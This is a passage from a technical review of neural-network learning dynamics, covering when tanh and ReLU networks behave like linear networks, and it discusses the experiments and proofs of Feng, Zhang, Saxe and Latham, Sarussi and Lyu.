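A single tanh unit preserves the order of its input sums, but two tanh units together can give the largest output to a sample in the middle. Feng and colleagues found that networks form such pairs when the circles in the images overlap completely, so that no linear network can reach the targets. When the circles overlap only partly, a linear solution exists, and the pairs became important only when the output target d was large. But large targets push tanh units into saturation regardless of the images. The pairs are therefore good evidence that a network uses its nonlinearity, but weaker evidence that it has learned something a linear network would miss.

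### How two units pick out a middle sample

In the fully overlapping set, all three images have the same circle in the same place, with brightness x = 1, 2 or 3, on a background of -1. The targets for the second output are -d, d and -d, so this output must rise and then fall as the circle gets brighter. No hidden unit can do this alone, because its input sum for the middle image is the average of its sums for the other two, and tanh is an increasing function, so its response to the middle image lies between its other two responses. The population count for the middle image must therefore be zero, and Feng and colleagues found that it was. It would also be zero in a linear network, so it results from the images and not from tanh.

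Two units with opposite output weights can produce the rise and fall. Take

f(x) = tanh(4(x - 1.5)) - tanh(4(x - 2.5)).

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first unit | -0.964 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Contribution of the second unit | 1.000 | 0.964 | -0.964 |
| Sum | 0.04 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| Sum without tanh | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first unit contributes about -1 for the first image and about 1 for the other two. The second unit contributes about 1 for the first two images and about -1 for the last. Both contributions are therefore positive only for the middle image, and they almost cancel for the other two. Without tanh, the sum would be 4(x - 1.5) - 4(x - 2.5), which is 4 at every brightness.

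The networks have no biases, but the background can set the switching points instead. If a unit's weights add up to 4 over the circle and to 6 over the background, its sum is 4x - 6, or 4(x - 1.5), so it switches at x = 1.5. A background total of 10 moves the switch to 2.5. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) also uses shifted switching points, in a network built by hand. The first layer consists of pairs of shifted tanh units with opposite signs, and the whole network produces a narrow bump around a chosen point.

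A pair gives roughly 0, 2 and 0, while the targets are -d, d and -d, so the network also needs units that lower the output for all three images. In the network with d = 200, Feng and colleagues found that only the two halves of the pair and these lowering units contribute to the second output. With p units of each half and q lowering units, all fully saturated, the outputs are -q, 2p - q and -q. These are equal in size when p = q, so 200 units split evenly among the three kinds can reach a size of about 67.

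No other arrangement can do better while output weights are at most 1. Each unit contributes some amounts c1, c2 and c3 to the second output for the three images. Since c2 lies between c1 and c3, c1 + c3 - c2 does too, so its size is at most 1. If the second output reaches -d, d and -d, this quantity adds up to -3d over the 200 units, so 3d is at most 200. In the experiment, the network met all its targets at d = 20. At d = 200, the first and third outputs reached about 100, but the second output varied in size between images.

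### The middle image and the choice of targets

A linear network can recognise the middle image if the largest output decides the class. Let the three outputs be 1.5 - x, 0 and x - 2.5. They are 0.5, 0 and -1.5 at x = 1; -0.5, 0 and -0.5 at x = 2; and -1.5, 0 and 0.5 at x = 3, so the correct output is the largest each time. But a linear network cannot make the second output positive for the middle image and negative for the other two.

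Training on numerical targets can fail to find this linear solution. Suppose we fit a linear function of brightness to each output's targets by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The second output becomes -d/3 for every image. The first output becomes 2d/3, -d/3 and -4d/3, and the third has the same values in reverse order. For the middle image, all three outputs are -d/3, so the correct output is no larger than the others. esl-notes' *4.2 Linear Regression of an Indicator Matrix* describes this effect, called masking, in an example where flat boundaries separate three classes perfectly but linear regression misses the middle class completely. The fully overlapping set therefore requires nonlinearity because of the combination of images and targets.

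### Why small weights leave the nonlinearity idle

The pair only works if its weights are large enough. If we replace the factor 4 with 0.1, the output becomes

tanh(0.1(x - 1.5)) - tanh(0.1(x - 2.5)),

which is 0.0989 for the first and third images and 0.0999 for the middle one. Without tanh it would be 0.1 for all three. The units are still nonlinear functions, and the middle image still gets the largest output, but the bump is only 0.001 high. To match the earlier bump of about 1.9 with output weights of at most 1, the network would need roughly 1,900 such pairs.

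For small sums u, tanh(u) is close to u - u³/3. If a factor a replaces the 4, the constant part of the pair's output is about a, and the output for the middle image exceeds the other two by about a³. Doubling a therefore doubles the constant part and makes this excess eight times larger. This explains why a tanh network can look linear while its weights are small, and why its nonlinearity may appear rather quickly as they grow.

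Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) found the same effect in a task without classes. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, they trained tanh networks with two hidden layers, of 25 and 20 units, to estimate how the constituents of a proton share its momentum. When the starting weights were small, the networks operated in a linear regime, which slowed training. Their result concerns the starting weights, while Feng and colleagues varied the size of the outputs at the end of training, but both affect how far the hidden units move along the tanh curve.

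### Circles that overlap only partly

In the third set of images, each circle has a region of its own, and all three share a central region. The second circle's own region is brightest in the second image, so a single hidden unit with positive weights there can respond most strongly to that image. In the shared centre, the second image again lies between the other two, so distinguishing it by the centre alone requires an opposed pair of units.

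Feng and colleagues call these two ways of working the linear and the nonlinear learning mode. In the linear mode, each unit can produce the right signs on its own, and other units only help the outputs reach the right size. In the nonlinear mode, groups of units must cooperate and reach the curved part of tanh. Feng and colleagues argue that cooperation is harder to establish, so a network uses the nonlinear mode only if the linear mode can't meet the targets.

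At d = 20, the tanh network's population counts developed almost exactly like the linear network's, and the weight-product maps looked similar. At d = 200, the first and third outputs still showed no qualitative change. But for the second output, the shared centre of the map took the sign it has in the fully overlapping set, and the second image's group was no longer the largest.

Feng and colleagues trained networks at a range of values of d and recorded the counts for the second output. The count for the second image, which reflects the linear feature, began to fall at about d = 60. The count for the first image rose and became the largest after d = 140. In work on other tasks, networks also learn linear structure first, although in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) the network also learns quadratic structure before its hidden units specialise.

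Much of this follows from the limit of 200 on the size of any output. If all 200 hidden units push one output equally in the right direction, with output weights of 1, we can calculate how large each unit's input must be:

| d | Contribution per unit | Input to tanh that this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.310 |
| 140 | 0.7 | 0.867 |
| 200 | 1 | no finite input is enough |

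At d = 20, the units can stay in the range where tanh deviates from a straight line by less than half a percent, but at d = 200 every unit would have to saturate. These are minimum requirements, so a network with d = 20 may still contain saturated units, especially after training by random search.

The actual requirements are higher because the three outputs share the hidden units. With three outputs and three images, 200 tanh units cannot bring all nine outputs above a size of 100, as we saw for the separate circles. The network therefore could no longer reach its targets by d = 140, when the first image's group became the largest. Above a size of about 67, close to where the counts begin to change, some units must contribute to more than one output.

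A linear network has no such limit. The three circles partly overlap, but each covers a region that the others don't, so the three images are linearly independent (no image is a weighted sum of the other two). A linear function can therefore take any chosen values on them. If the linear network meets its targets at d = 20, it can meet them at d = 200 with larger weights. Feng and colleagues' claim that the linear features are insufficient at large d is true only in the sense that tanh units with limited output weights cannot reach the targets.

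### Opposed pairs without a nonlinear feature

Opposed pairs can appear even when the images contain no region that calls for them. In the arrangement of four sets of 50 units that brings all nine outputs to 100 on the separate circles, the second output adds the set for the second image and subtracts the other three. The subtracted sets contribute as follows, per unit:

| Subtracted set | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
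|---|---|---|---|
| Set for image 1 | -1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set for image 3 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Set that gives 1 for every image | -1 | -1 | -1 |

The first two rows are an opposed pair. They cancel for images 1 and 3 and add up for image 2. The third row is a set of lowering units. Feng and colleagues found the same three kinds of unit behind the second output in the fully overlapping set. Here, though, the circles do not overlap, and a linear network could meet the same targets.

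Ties could also explain the change in the counts. A unit from the first row contributes almost equally for images 2 and 3, so a tiny difference decides which image's group it joins. On the separate circles, such ties could break either way, and if they split evenly, the second image's group would have about 117 of the 200 units. On partly overlapping circles, the shared centre can break the ties. A small positive path strength there favours the third image, which is brightest, and a small negative one favours the first. If the units from the first row had positive path strengths in the centre and those from the other two rows had negative ones, the counts would be 100 for the first image and 50 for each of the others. The first image's group would then be the largest, as in the experiment, although each unit's contribution would be nearly the same as before.

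The trained network may have used a different arrangement. The maps partly support Feng and colleagues, because the weights in the shared centre changed considerably, as their account predicts. But saturated units hardly respond to small changes in their input, so a large weight on a region does not establish that the output depends on that region. A more direct test would be to give the shared centre the same brightness in all three images and measure how much the second output changes.

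### Ten handwritten digits

Feng and colleagues also used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They first trained tanh networks with 600 hidden units and ten outputs on one image of each digit. At d = 30, the largest group for every output was the one for its own digit. At d = 75, this was no longer true for five outputs. In the output for the digit 1, for example, the group for its own image was quite small, and the group for the digit 2 was the largest. Other units must therefore have offset that group when the input was a 2.

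The weight-product maps were slightly more fragmented at d = 75 but otherwise much the same, and Feng and colleagues accept that the maps alone can hardly show whether the nonlinear mode is active. In the circle images, the shared centre is one large region, while in digits the places where one image's brightness lies between those of others are small and scattered.

The change again occurs near the largest d that the network can reach without sharing hidden units between outputs. With 600 hidden units and ten outputs, each output could have 60 units to itself, which limits d to 60 if output weights are at most 1. The two targets, 30 and 75, lie on either side of this limit. In the circle experiment, the limit is 67 and the first change occurs near 60. Two cases are limited evidence, but the idea is easy to test. Doubling the number of hidden units should roughly double the d at which the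 change occurs.

### Six hundred handwritten digits

Population counts stop being useful when there are many training images, because 600 hidden units divided among 600 images leave an average of one unit in each group. Feng and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on new digits. They trained a linear and a tanh network, each with 600 hidden units, on the first 600 MNIST images and chose the best d and gain for each. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but the tanh network was about 8% more accurate on the test images.

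They concluded that every training image contains enough linearly separable features to classify it, and that the images also contain linearly inseparable features which only the tanh network can learn. The first conclusion does not follow. By Cover's formula, any labelling of 600 points with 784 inputs is linearly separable if the points are in general position. Real digits do not quite satisfy this condition, since many pixels near the edge are blank in almost every image. But even if the points were in general position in only 400 dimensions, a random division of them into two classes would almost certainly be separable. The linear network classified every training image correctly, but it might have done so with random labels too.

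The 8% gap is more informative because it was measured on images outside the training set. It shows that the two trained networks computed different functions, but the difference need not have come from a separate class of features, since the networks also had different settings. The linear network worked best with d = 180 and a gain of 0.013, and the tanh network with d = 70 and a gain of 0.15. In a linear network, only the ratio of d to the gain matters, because the gain multiplies the output. That ratio is about 13,800 for the linear network and 470 for the tanh network, so training required much larger weight products in the linear one.

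The gap also depends on how the networks are built and trained. Lin and colleagues, who used 2,048 hidden units, found no such gap on small training sets, and the rank distributions also matched at 600 images. So with the same amount of data from the same collection, a tanh network can look linear in one experiment and perform clearly better than a linear network in another. The two experiments differ in width, training method and how they set targets, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

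The most direct evidence of nonlinearity in the 2022 experiments comes from the outputs of the hidden units. Feng and colleagues plotted the distribution of these outputs in tanh networks trained on the 600 digits, for d = 30, 70 and 100 at a gain of 0.15, and for gains of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 at d = 70. As d or the gain increased, fewer outputs lay near zero and more lay close to -1 or 1. The maps and counts cannot show this change. Test accuracy rose and then fell as d or the gain increased, so the most accurate networks had some saturated units, but not the largest number.

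Feng and colleagues attribute this to a balance between the two modes. With too little saturation, the network misses the inseparable features. With too much, it has too few units left for the separable ones and reacts too strongly to small changes in the input. The distributions fit this account but do not establish it. A saturated unit need not belong to an opposed pair, and a larger d could reduce accuracy on its own by forcing the network to fit its training images more tightly relative to its capacity.

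Feng and colleagues advise choosing an error function that a network cannot easily satisfy with linear features, by combining a large target size d with limited weights. Many classifiers instead use the softmax cost function, which has no fixed target size and keeps falling as the correct output grows relative to the others. They suggest that long training then has the same effect as a large d. Consistent with this, the tanh and linear networks in Lin and colleagues' experiments were equally accurate early in training on the full 60,000 digits, and their accuracies diverged only later.

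### Wider and deeper networks

Feng and colleagues next varied the number of hidden units, still with 600 training digits and a gain of 0.15, and looked for the best d at each width. Test accuracy rose with width and levelled off at around 1,500 units. The share of strongly saturated units increased at first, then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width, so the number of saturated units stayed roughly constant. They infer that the network needs only a fixed number of saturated units to extract the nonlinear features, and that additional units work in the linear range.

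Part of the decline may have a simpler explanation. If more units together produce the same output, each can contribute less and stay closer to zero. The best d also increased considerably with width, which has the opposite effect, so the comparison does not isolate either effect. Repeating it at a fixed d, and then at a fixed ratio of d to width, would separate them.

Adding hidden layers of 600 units also improved accuracy. The best d was about the same with one, two or three hidden layers. With three, a wide range of values worked almost equally well, so deeper networks are easier to tune. Deeper networks also had fewer strongly saturated units in the first hidden layer, but they were not necessarily more linear overall, because the nonlinearity could have moved to later layers.

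Feng and colleagues explain the benefit of depth by the number of weight paths. A network with one hidden layer of 1,200 units has about 9 million paths from inputs to outputs, while one with two hidden layers of 600 has about 2.8 billion. They argue that the additional paths give the deeper network more freedom to form both modes, although they leave the details for future work. But paths share weights, so a network cannot adjust them independently, and the deeper network has fewer weights than the wider one (836,400 versus 952,800). A linear network with the same two hidden layers would also have 2.8 billion paths, yet it could compute only a single linear map. Any advantage of the deeper tanh network must therefore come from applying tanh twice, which the path count does not measure.

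## When does a ReLU network learn exactly as a linear network does?

The experiments so far compare trained networks using measures that can miss part of their nonlinearity, but one case has an exact answer. In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove that on certain symmetric data, a ReLU or leaky ReLU network computes a linear function throughout training, and that this function follows the same path as a linear network's, only more slowly. The network's hidden units still respond very differently from linear ones.

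The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and no biases (constants that units add to their sums). Theorists often leave out biases to simplify their proofs. Some practical image denoisers also lack them, so that doubling the input's brightness doubles the output's.

### A linear part and an even part

Let a be the slope of leaky ReLU for negative sums, so that a = 0 gives plain ReLU and a = 1 gives a linear unit. For every sum z,

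s(z) = (1+a)/2 · z + (1-a)/2 · |z|.

If z is positive, the two coefficients add up to 1. If z is negative, |z| is -z, and the coefficients combine to a.

Now give hidden unit h the input weights w_h and the output weight v_h. The network's output is the sum of v_h s(w_h·x) over all hidden units, and the formula splits it into two parts:

f(x) = (1+a)/2 · Σ v_h (w_h·x) + (1-a)/2 · Σ v_h |w_h·x|.

The first part is linear. The second is even, meaning it has the same value at x and -x. A function is odd if its value at -x is minus its value at x. An odd function has no even part, so the only odd functions these networks can compute are linear.

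In a tanh network, the weight-product map describes how the output responds to small changes around an input of zero. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the map multiplied by (1+a)/2 gives the linear part of the output exactly, at every input, and leaves out only the even part. Adding f(x) and f(-x) gives twice the even part, so the network is linear if this sum is zero for every x. This check can't show whether a tanh network without biases is linear, because tanh is odd and the sum is therefore always zero.

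### Why the even part drops out of learning

The theorem requires symmetric data, in which each input x and its mirror image -x appear equally often and have opposite targets. Inputs drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero also qualify in the limit of infinitely many samples, if the target is an odd function of the input.

Let e(x) be the error, meaning the target minus the output. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights of hidden unit h in proportion to these averages over the data:

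change in v_h: average of e(x) s(w_h·x)

change in w_h: average of e(x) v_h s'(w_h·x) x

Suppose that the network computes a linear function at some moment. Its output and the target are then both odd, so the error is odd too. In the first average, the even part of s contributes e(x)|w_h·x|, which has opposite values at x and -x and therefore averages to zero. In the second, the slope s' is (1+a)/2 plus or minus (1-a)/2, depending on the sign of w_h·x. The part that depends on the sign contributes a product of three odd factors (the error, the sign and x), and this averages to zero as well. What remains is

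change in v_h: (1+a)/2 · average of e(x) (w_h·x)

change in w_h: (1+a)/2 · v_h · average of e(x) x

These are the learning equations of a linear network, multiplied by (1+a)/2. A ReLU network therefore learns at half the speed of a linear one. Intuitively, each ReLU unit learns only from the half of the inputs that activate it, but by symmetry this half contains the same information as the whole. The theorem explains why the same three researchers had earlier observed ReLU networks taking about twice as long as linear ones on a similar task.

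The argument also works for the logistic loss, a common error function for classification. With this loss, e(x) becomes y/(1 + exp(y f(x))), where y is the label. This expression is also odd when y and f are odd.

### How small initial weights make the network linear

The derivation assumed that the network already computes a linear function, which a network with random weights does not. But if those weights are small, the output is close to zero at first, so the error is almost equal to the target. The error is therefore odd whatever the network computes, and the even part drops out from the beginning.

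Let u be the direction of the average of y(x)x over the data, where y(x) is the target. At this early stage, v_h grows at a rate proportional to the component of w_h along u, and that component grows at a rate proportional to v_h, so both grow exponentially. The components of w_h perpendicular to u hardly change. By the time the weights are large enough to noticeably affect the network's output, each unit's input weights are close to v_h u, so the input weights of all units lie nearly along a single line.

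Each term of the even part is then v_h|v_h| times |u·x|. The terms cancel if the squared positive output weights and the squared negative ones have the same sum. Zhang and colleagues assume this balance, which holds for random initial weights as the network becomes infinitely wide. They also assume that the units start exactly along one line. Training preserves both properties because it scales every output weight by the same factor and turns all the units together.

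### The time course and the simulations

A closed formula describes the learning if the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Let k be the length of the average of y(x)x, and let τ be one divided by the learning rate. If the units start along u, the output at time t is m(t)(u·x), with

m(t) = k / (1 + (k/m0 - 1) exp(-(1+a)kt/τ)),

where m0 is the initial value of m. This is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and levels off at k. Zhang and colleagues' full formula also covers units that start along another direction, which then turns towards u.

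The next table gives the results for k = 1, τ = 1 and m0 = 0.001. The linear network starts with the same output, so its initial weights are smaller.

| Network | Speed | Size of weights | Time to half the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 3.45 |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 6.28 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 1.41 | 6.91 |

Zhang and colleagues checked the theorem by training networks with several values of a. The error curves matched the formula, and rescaling time put them on a single curve. The rescaled weights differed from those of the linear network by less than 0.3%, even though the networks started from small random weights that did not exactly satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

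Training on the squared error ends at the least-squares solution. No other weights can give a lower error on symmetric data, because the squared error is the error of the network's linear part plus the average square of its even part. With the logistic loss and separable classes, training ends at the flat boundary furthest from the nearest samples, as Lyu and colleagues had already proved for leaky ReLU.

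### Silent units with a linear output

The simplest network of this kind has two ReLU units and computes

ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) = z.

If z is 3, the first unit contributes 3 and the second contributes nothing. If z is -3, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes -3. Each unit outputs zero for half of all inputs, but together they compute a linear function. The balanced leaky ReLU pair described earlier works the same way, except that both of its units contribute whether z is positive or negative.

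In the trained network, units with positive output weights respond only when the output is positive, and the others respond only when it is negative. If the network classifies every sample correctly, each group therefore responds to only one of the two classes. In the corresponding linear network, which has the same weights apart from their scale, every unit responds to both classes, with opposite signs. An experimenter who recorded the ReLU units might still reasonably conclude that they are specialised nonlinear detectors.

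Silent units, abrupt changes of slope and strong preferences for one class are therefore not evidence that a network's output is nonlinear. The input gradient is constant because one group of units switches on exactly where the other switches off. The ReLU and linear networks compute the same function, but they respond differently when they lose the same units. Removing all units with negative output weights would leave the ReLU network with an output of zero for one class, whereas the linear network would keep half of its output for both classes.

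### Several linear networks in one

Without the symmetry, a ReLU network can learn like several separate linear networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on two inputs at right angles to each other. The hidden units split into two groups, each aligned with one input, and the network's error fell just as it did for two linear networks trained on one input each. With more inputs, all at right angles to each other, the ReLU network learned like two linear networks, one trained on the positively labeled inputs and the other on the negatively labeled ones.

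Inputs at right angles are always linearly separable, so this is a separable task on which the ReLU network need not end up linear. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target -1. If the initial weights are very small, the two groups end up computing

f(x) = ReLU(x1) - ReLU(x2).

A matched linear network with small initial weights learns x1 - x2. The ReLU network agrees with it on both samples and wherever neither input is negative, but the ReLU network's boundary is not straight. Sarussi and colleagues used the function this ReLU network computes to show this failure of plain ReLU.

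The second case is XOR, in which (1, 1) and (-1, -1) belong to one class and (1, -1) and (-1, 1) to the other, so no flat boundary separates the classes. The targets are the same at x and -x, so a ReLU network must fit them entirely with its even part, for example with (|x1 + x2| - |x1 - x2|)/2. Yet the ReLU network's error curve closely matched that of four linear networks, each trained on one point. Linear networks can therefore closely describe a network's learning even when the function it learns is strongly nonlinear.

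### Deeper networks

The split into a linear and an even part fails with more than one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues give the example

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) - ReLU(x2)) - ReLU(ReLU(-x1) - ReLU(-x2)),

which is odd but not linear. It equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so a linear function would have to equal 1 at (1, 1), but g is 0 there.

Deep ReLU networks can still become linear when the target is linear. Zhang and colleagues trained deep linear and ReLU networks from the same small initial weights, on a dataset that included the mirror image of every input. In the linear network, every weight matrix came close to rank one, with all its rows nearly multiples of a single row. The ReLU network had the same structure in its first and last layers. In its middle layers, the weights that were negative in the linear network were close to zero, which left two separate groups of positive weights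 and a rank-two matrix.

One of these two groups carries the signal when the output should be positive, and the other carries it when the output should be negative. Only the first hidden layer separates the two cases. From the second hidden layer onward, all inputs and weights are non-negative, so the units are linear in the way that *Linearity-based neural network compression* exploits. The network's output is exactly half of what the product of all its weight matrices would give, however many layers it has.

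Zhang and colleagues proved that once a network has this structure, it keeps it and computes a linear function for the rest of training. The claim that training always produces this structure is still a conjecture based on simulations.

### When linearity means failure

A network that can only behave linearly will fail on a nonlinear task. This is a real risk because researchers sometimes add mirrored samples to training data on purpose, as Lyu and colleagues did in their analysis of separable classes. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) warn in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, an earlier version of the same paper, that adding these samples can make a network fail on a task it might otherwise have learned.

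Four points are enough to show how. Let (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, -1) be positive and (0.2, 0.2) negative. The negative point lies inside the triangle formed by the positive ones, so no straight line separates the classes. But four ReLU units without biases can compute

f(x) = 2|x1 - x2| - (x1 + x2),

which gives 1, 1 and 2 for the positive points and -0.4 for the negative one.

If we add the mirror image of every point, with the opposite label, no ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases can classify the enlarged data set, however wide it is or however long it trains. To classify x as positive and -x as negative, the network's linear part at x must be larger than the absolute value of its even part, and therefore positive. The linear part would then have to be positive at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, -1). But these points add up to zero, so the values of any linear function at them also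 add up to zero and cannot all be positive. Zhang and colleagues found the same failure on a fan-shaped data set with this symmetry, while a deeper ReLU network classified it correctly.

A ReLU network trained on almost symmetric data can take a long time to find a nonlinear solution. Zhang and colleagues took a symmetric set of six points and moved one of them from (1, 0) to (1, δ). The ReLU network first followed the linear network to a nearly linear solution. It stayed there for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ before it found a nonlinear one. An experimenter who stopped training during this period could easily mistake a slow nonlinear network for a linear one. The final boundaries passed close to the samples, so small changes to the inputs could probably change their predicted class.

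A ReLU network can still learn a linear solution from asymmetric data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Boursier and Flammarion in which the inputs are symmetric and the targets are a linear function plus random noise. With enough samples, the noise averages out, so the ReLU network converges to the least-squares solution.

Few real data sets are close to symmetric. Pixel values in photographs are usually zero or more, so negating them does not produce another possible photograph. The circle images used by Feng and colleagues also lack negated counterparts, and their networks used tanh rather than ReLU, so the theorem does not explain why those networks resembled linear ones.

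### Biases and large initial weights

Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the predicted class cannot change along a ray from the origin. No ReLU network without biases, shallow or deep, can therefore separate points near the origin from points in a ring around them. Biases remove this limit, and they also make odd nonlinear functions possible with a single hidden layer. If both units of a pair have the same positive bias b, the output

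ReLU(z + b) - ReLU(-z + b)

has a slope of 2 between -b and b and a slope of 1 outside.

Training can push the biases in this direction even on symmetric data. The change in a unit's bias is the average of e(x) v_h s'(w_h·x), without the additional factor x. The error and the sign-dependent part of the slope are both odd, so their product is even and does not average to zero. Suppose a ReLU network without biases has reached the least-squares solution for targets of 1 and -1 and classifies every sample correctly. If we allow the biases to change, they will all start to grow unless the outputs have the same size for every sample. As they grow, the network leaves the linear solution because the steeper middle section fits the targets better.

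Biases can make a difference, despite a common argument that they don't. The argument is that a network without biases can imitate them if every input includes an additional 1. But adding the 1 removes the data's symmetry, because the mirror image of (x, 1) is (-x, -1), which never occurs in such data. Even so, biases do not always lead to nonlinearity. Zhang and colleagues cite Holzmüller and Steinwart, who found that leaky ReLU networks with biases perform linear regression on certain data with one input variable, because the biases hardly move from their initial value of zero.

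Large initial weights remove the early phase in which all units line up. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which parts of the theorem still hold, but the even part is no longer guaranteed to vanish away from the samples. For example, if x2 is zero in every sample, training never changes the weights on x2, because their gradient contains x2 as a factor. For inputs of the form (0, x2), the even part is (1-a)/2 · |x2| times the sum of v_h|q_h|, where q_h is unit h's initial weight on x2. The even part is usually negligible when the initial weights are small, but when they are large the network can be clearly nonlinear in x2.

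## Why do hidden units gather into two groups, and when is the boundary then straight?

Few data sets are symmetric, but networks trained on asymmetric separable data can also learn a nearly straight boundary. Sarussi and colleagues trained a leaky ReLU network with 100 hidden units on separable points in a plane. When the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the units' weight vectors formed two tight groups and the boundary was straight. With a standard deviation of 30, they pointed in many directions and the boundary was curved.

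This difference is not due to a failure to fit the training data. Sarussi and colleagues proved that gradient descent on one sample at a time makes the logistic loss arbitrarily low, for any number of hidden units and any size of starting weights. Their networks train only the input weights. The output weights are fixed at the same size, positive for half of the hidden units and negative for the other half, and I will call these the positive and negative units.

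The proof also explains why the two halves move apart. Because the data are linearly separable, there is a weight vector w* for which w*·x has the same sign as the label y for every sample x. Each update moves the weight vectors of the positive units in the direction of yx and those of the negative units in the opposite direction. Every update therefore moves all positive units towards w* and all negative units away from it. This separates the two halves but does not bring the weight vectors within each half close together.

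### How tight the groups must be

Let w be the average weight vector of the positive units and u that of the negative units. Let r be the largest distance between any unit's weight vector and the average of its group. Sarussi and colleagues proved that the network gives an input x the same class as the linear function (w - u)·x whenever

|(w - u)·x| ≥ 2r|x|,

where |x| is the length of x. The smaller r is, the more inputs meet this condition. If r is zero, the whole boundary is straight.

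The proof compares each unit's input sum with its group's average sum. They differ by at most r|x|, so if the average is further from zero than this, all sums in the group have the same sign. Suppose this is true of both groups. If all sums are positive, the output is proportional to (w - u)·x. If all are negative, the output is the same expression multiplied by the small slope of leaky ReLU, which does not change its sign. If the two groups' sums have opposite signs, the output and (w - u)·x both have the sign of the positive units' sums. The factor of 2 in the condition covers the remaining inputs, for which one group's sums have mixed signs.

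For example, suppose two positive units have weights (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1), and two negative units both have weights (-1, 0). The output weights are 1 for the positive units and -1 for the negative ones, and the slope for negative sums is 0.1. The averages are (1, 0) and (-1, 0), and r is 0.1, so the theorem applies except within 5.7 degrees of the vertical axis. Inside this wedge, the boundary bends at the origin. It is the set x1 = -0.029|x2|, two half-lines that each lean 1.7 degrees from the vertical.

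With many inputs, even a narrow wedge can contain almost every direction. If the weights had the same proportions in a network with 784 inputs, more than 99% of random directions would fall inside the wedge. The theorem is therefore informative only if r is very small or the real samples lie well away from the boundary.

Sarussi and colleagues checked this for Gaussian data and for pairs of MNIST digits, such as 0 and 1 or 3 and 5. After each pass through the training data, they calculated r and the share of training and test points inside the wedge. With small starting weights, this share fell to zero, so the network classified all the data as a linear function would. With large starting weights, the share stayed above zero.

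Tight groups are sufficient for a straight boundary in a leaky ReLU network, but not necessary. Suppose the positive units have weights (1, 1) and (1, -1) and the negative units have (-1, -1) and (-1, 1). The spread r is 1, and the theorem covers only inputs on the horizontal axis. But each positive unit is paired with a negative unit of opposite weights, so the output is exactly 2.2 x1 and the boundary is straight.

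For plain ReLU, tight groups are not sufficient either, as the two-unit network that is silent in a quarter of the plane showed earlier.

### Why small starting weights lead to tight groups

On symmetric data, all positive units receive almost the same push early in training, so they move together and the distances between them barely change. If these distances are around 0.001 and the units move by 1, the units end up very close together compared with how far they have moved. If the distances are around 30, the same movement hardly changes the units' directions.

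In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) analysed leaky ReLU networks whose output weights are also trained. They used the logistic loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Let p be the component of a unit's input weights along the average of yx over the samples, and let v be its output weight. As in the early phase that Zhang and colleagues describe, p grows at a rate λv and v at a rate λp, where λ depends only on the data and the activation function. The sum p + v therefore grows like exp(λt), while the difference p - v shrinks like exp(-λt), so p and v soon become almost equal. This splits the units into two groups. Units that start with p + v positive end up pointing along the average of yx with a positive output weight, while those that start with p + v negative end up pointing the opposite way with a negative output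 weight.

Suppose a unit starts with p = 0.001, v = -0.0004 and a component of 0.001 perpendicular to the average. At time 5/λ, p and v are both about 0.045, and v has changed sign. The perpendicular component is still 0.001, so the unit now points within 1.3 degrees of the average. If all its starting weights were ten times smaller, it would take only 2.3/λ longer to reach the same size, and its perpendicular component would be ten times smaller.

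### When all units in a group agree

On asymmetric data, the early push on a unit depends on which samples give it a positive input sum, so units in the same group can be pushed in different directions. Sarussi and colleagues found a condition under which gradient flow still brings each group to a single direction, which makes the boundary straight. From some point late in training onward, the input sums of all positive units must have the same sign on any given training sample, and the same must hold among the negative units. The units in a group may still point in quite different directions when this begins.

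This works because, after long training, each unit's input weights approach a weighted sum of the training samples. Each sample's weight in this sum is a factor shared by all units in the group, multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function at that sample. If two units in a group have the same sign for every sample, they also have the same slope at every sample, so their weighted sums are the same.

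Units in the same group can agree on a point's class and still be wrong. Sarussi and colleagues trained a network on two opposite Gaussian clouds and one positive outlier. The network classified every training point correctly, and the units in each group came to agree on every point, but the positive units did not all classify the data correctly on their own.

In a stricter case, every positive unit classifies all samples correctly and every negative unit gives them all the opposite sign. Under some further conditions, the two groups then approach the directions of the vectors w and u that minimise |w|² + |u|² subject to

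w·x - a(u·x) ≥ 1 for every positive sample,

u·x - a(w·x) ≥ 1 for every negative sample,

where a is the slope of leaky ReLU for negative sums. In experiments with two Gaussian clouds, the trained weights and boundary closely matched this prediction. If the data are symmetric, the solution has u = -w, and the boundary is the straight one furthest from the nearest samples. If a is close to zero, w depends almost entirely on the positive samples and u on the negative ones.

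This result's weakness is that nobody can check the agreement condition before training. Lyu and colleagues note that it is unclear in advance why the condition should hold, and they avoid assuming it by analyzing all of training on symmetric data.

### The linear classifier with the largest margin

The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest sample. For a network with one hidden layer, Lyu and colleagues define the margin as the smallest value of y f(x) over the samples, divided by the sum of all squared weights. They divide by this sum because doubling every weight quadruples the output without changing any predicted class.

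On symmetric data, no nonlinear network of this kind has a larger margin than the best linear one. To see this, take any leaky ReLU network, add a copy of each unit with the signs of all its weights reversed, and divide all weights by the square root of 2. The sum of squared weights stays the same, and the output becomes

(f(x) - f(-x))/2.

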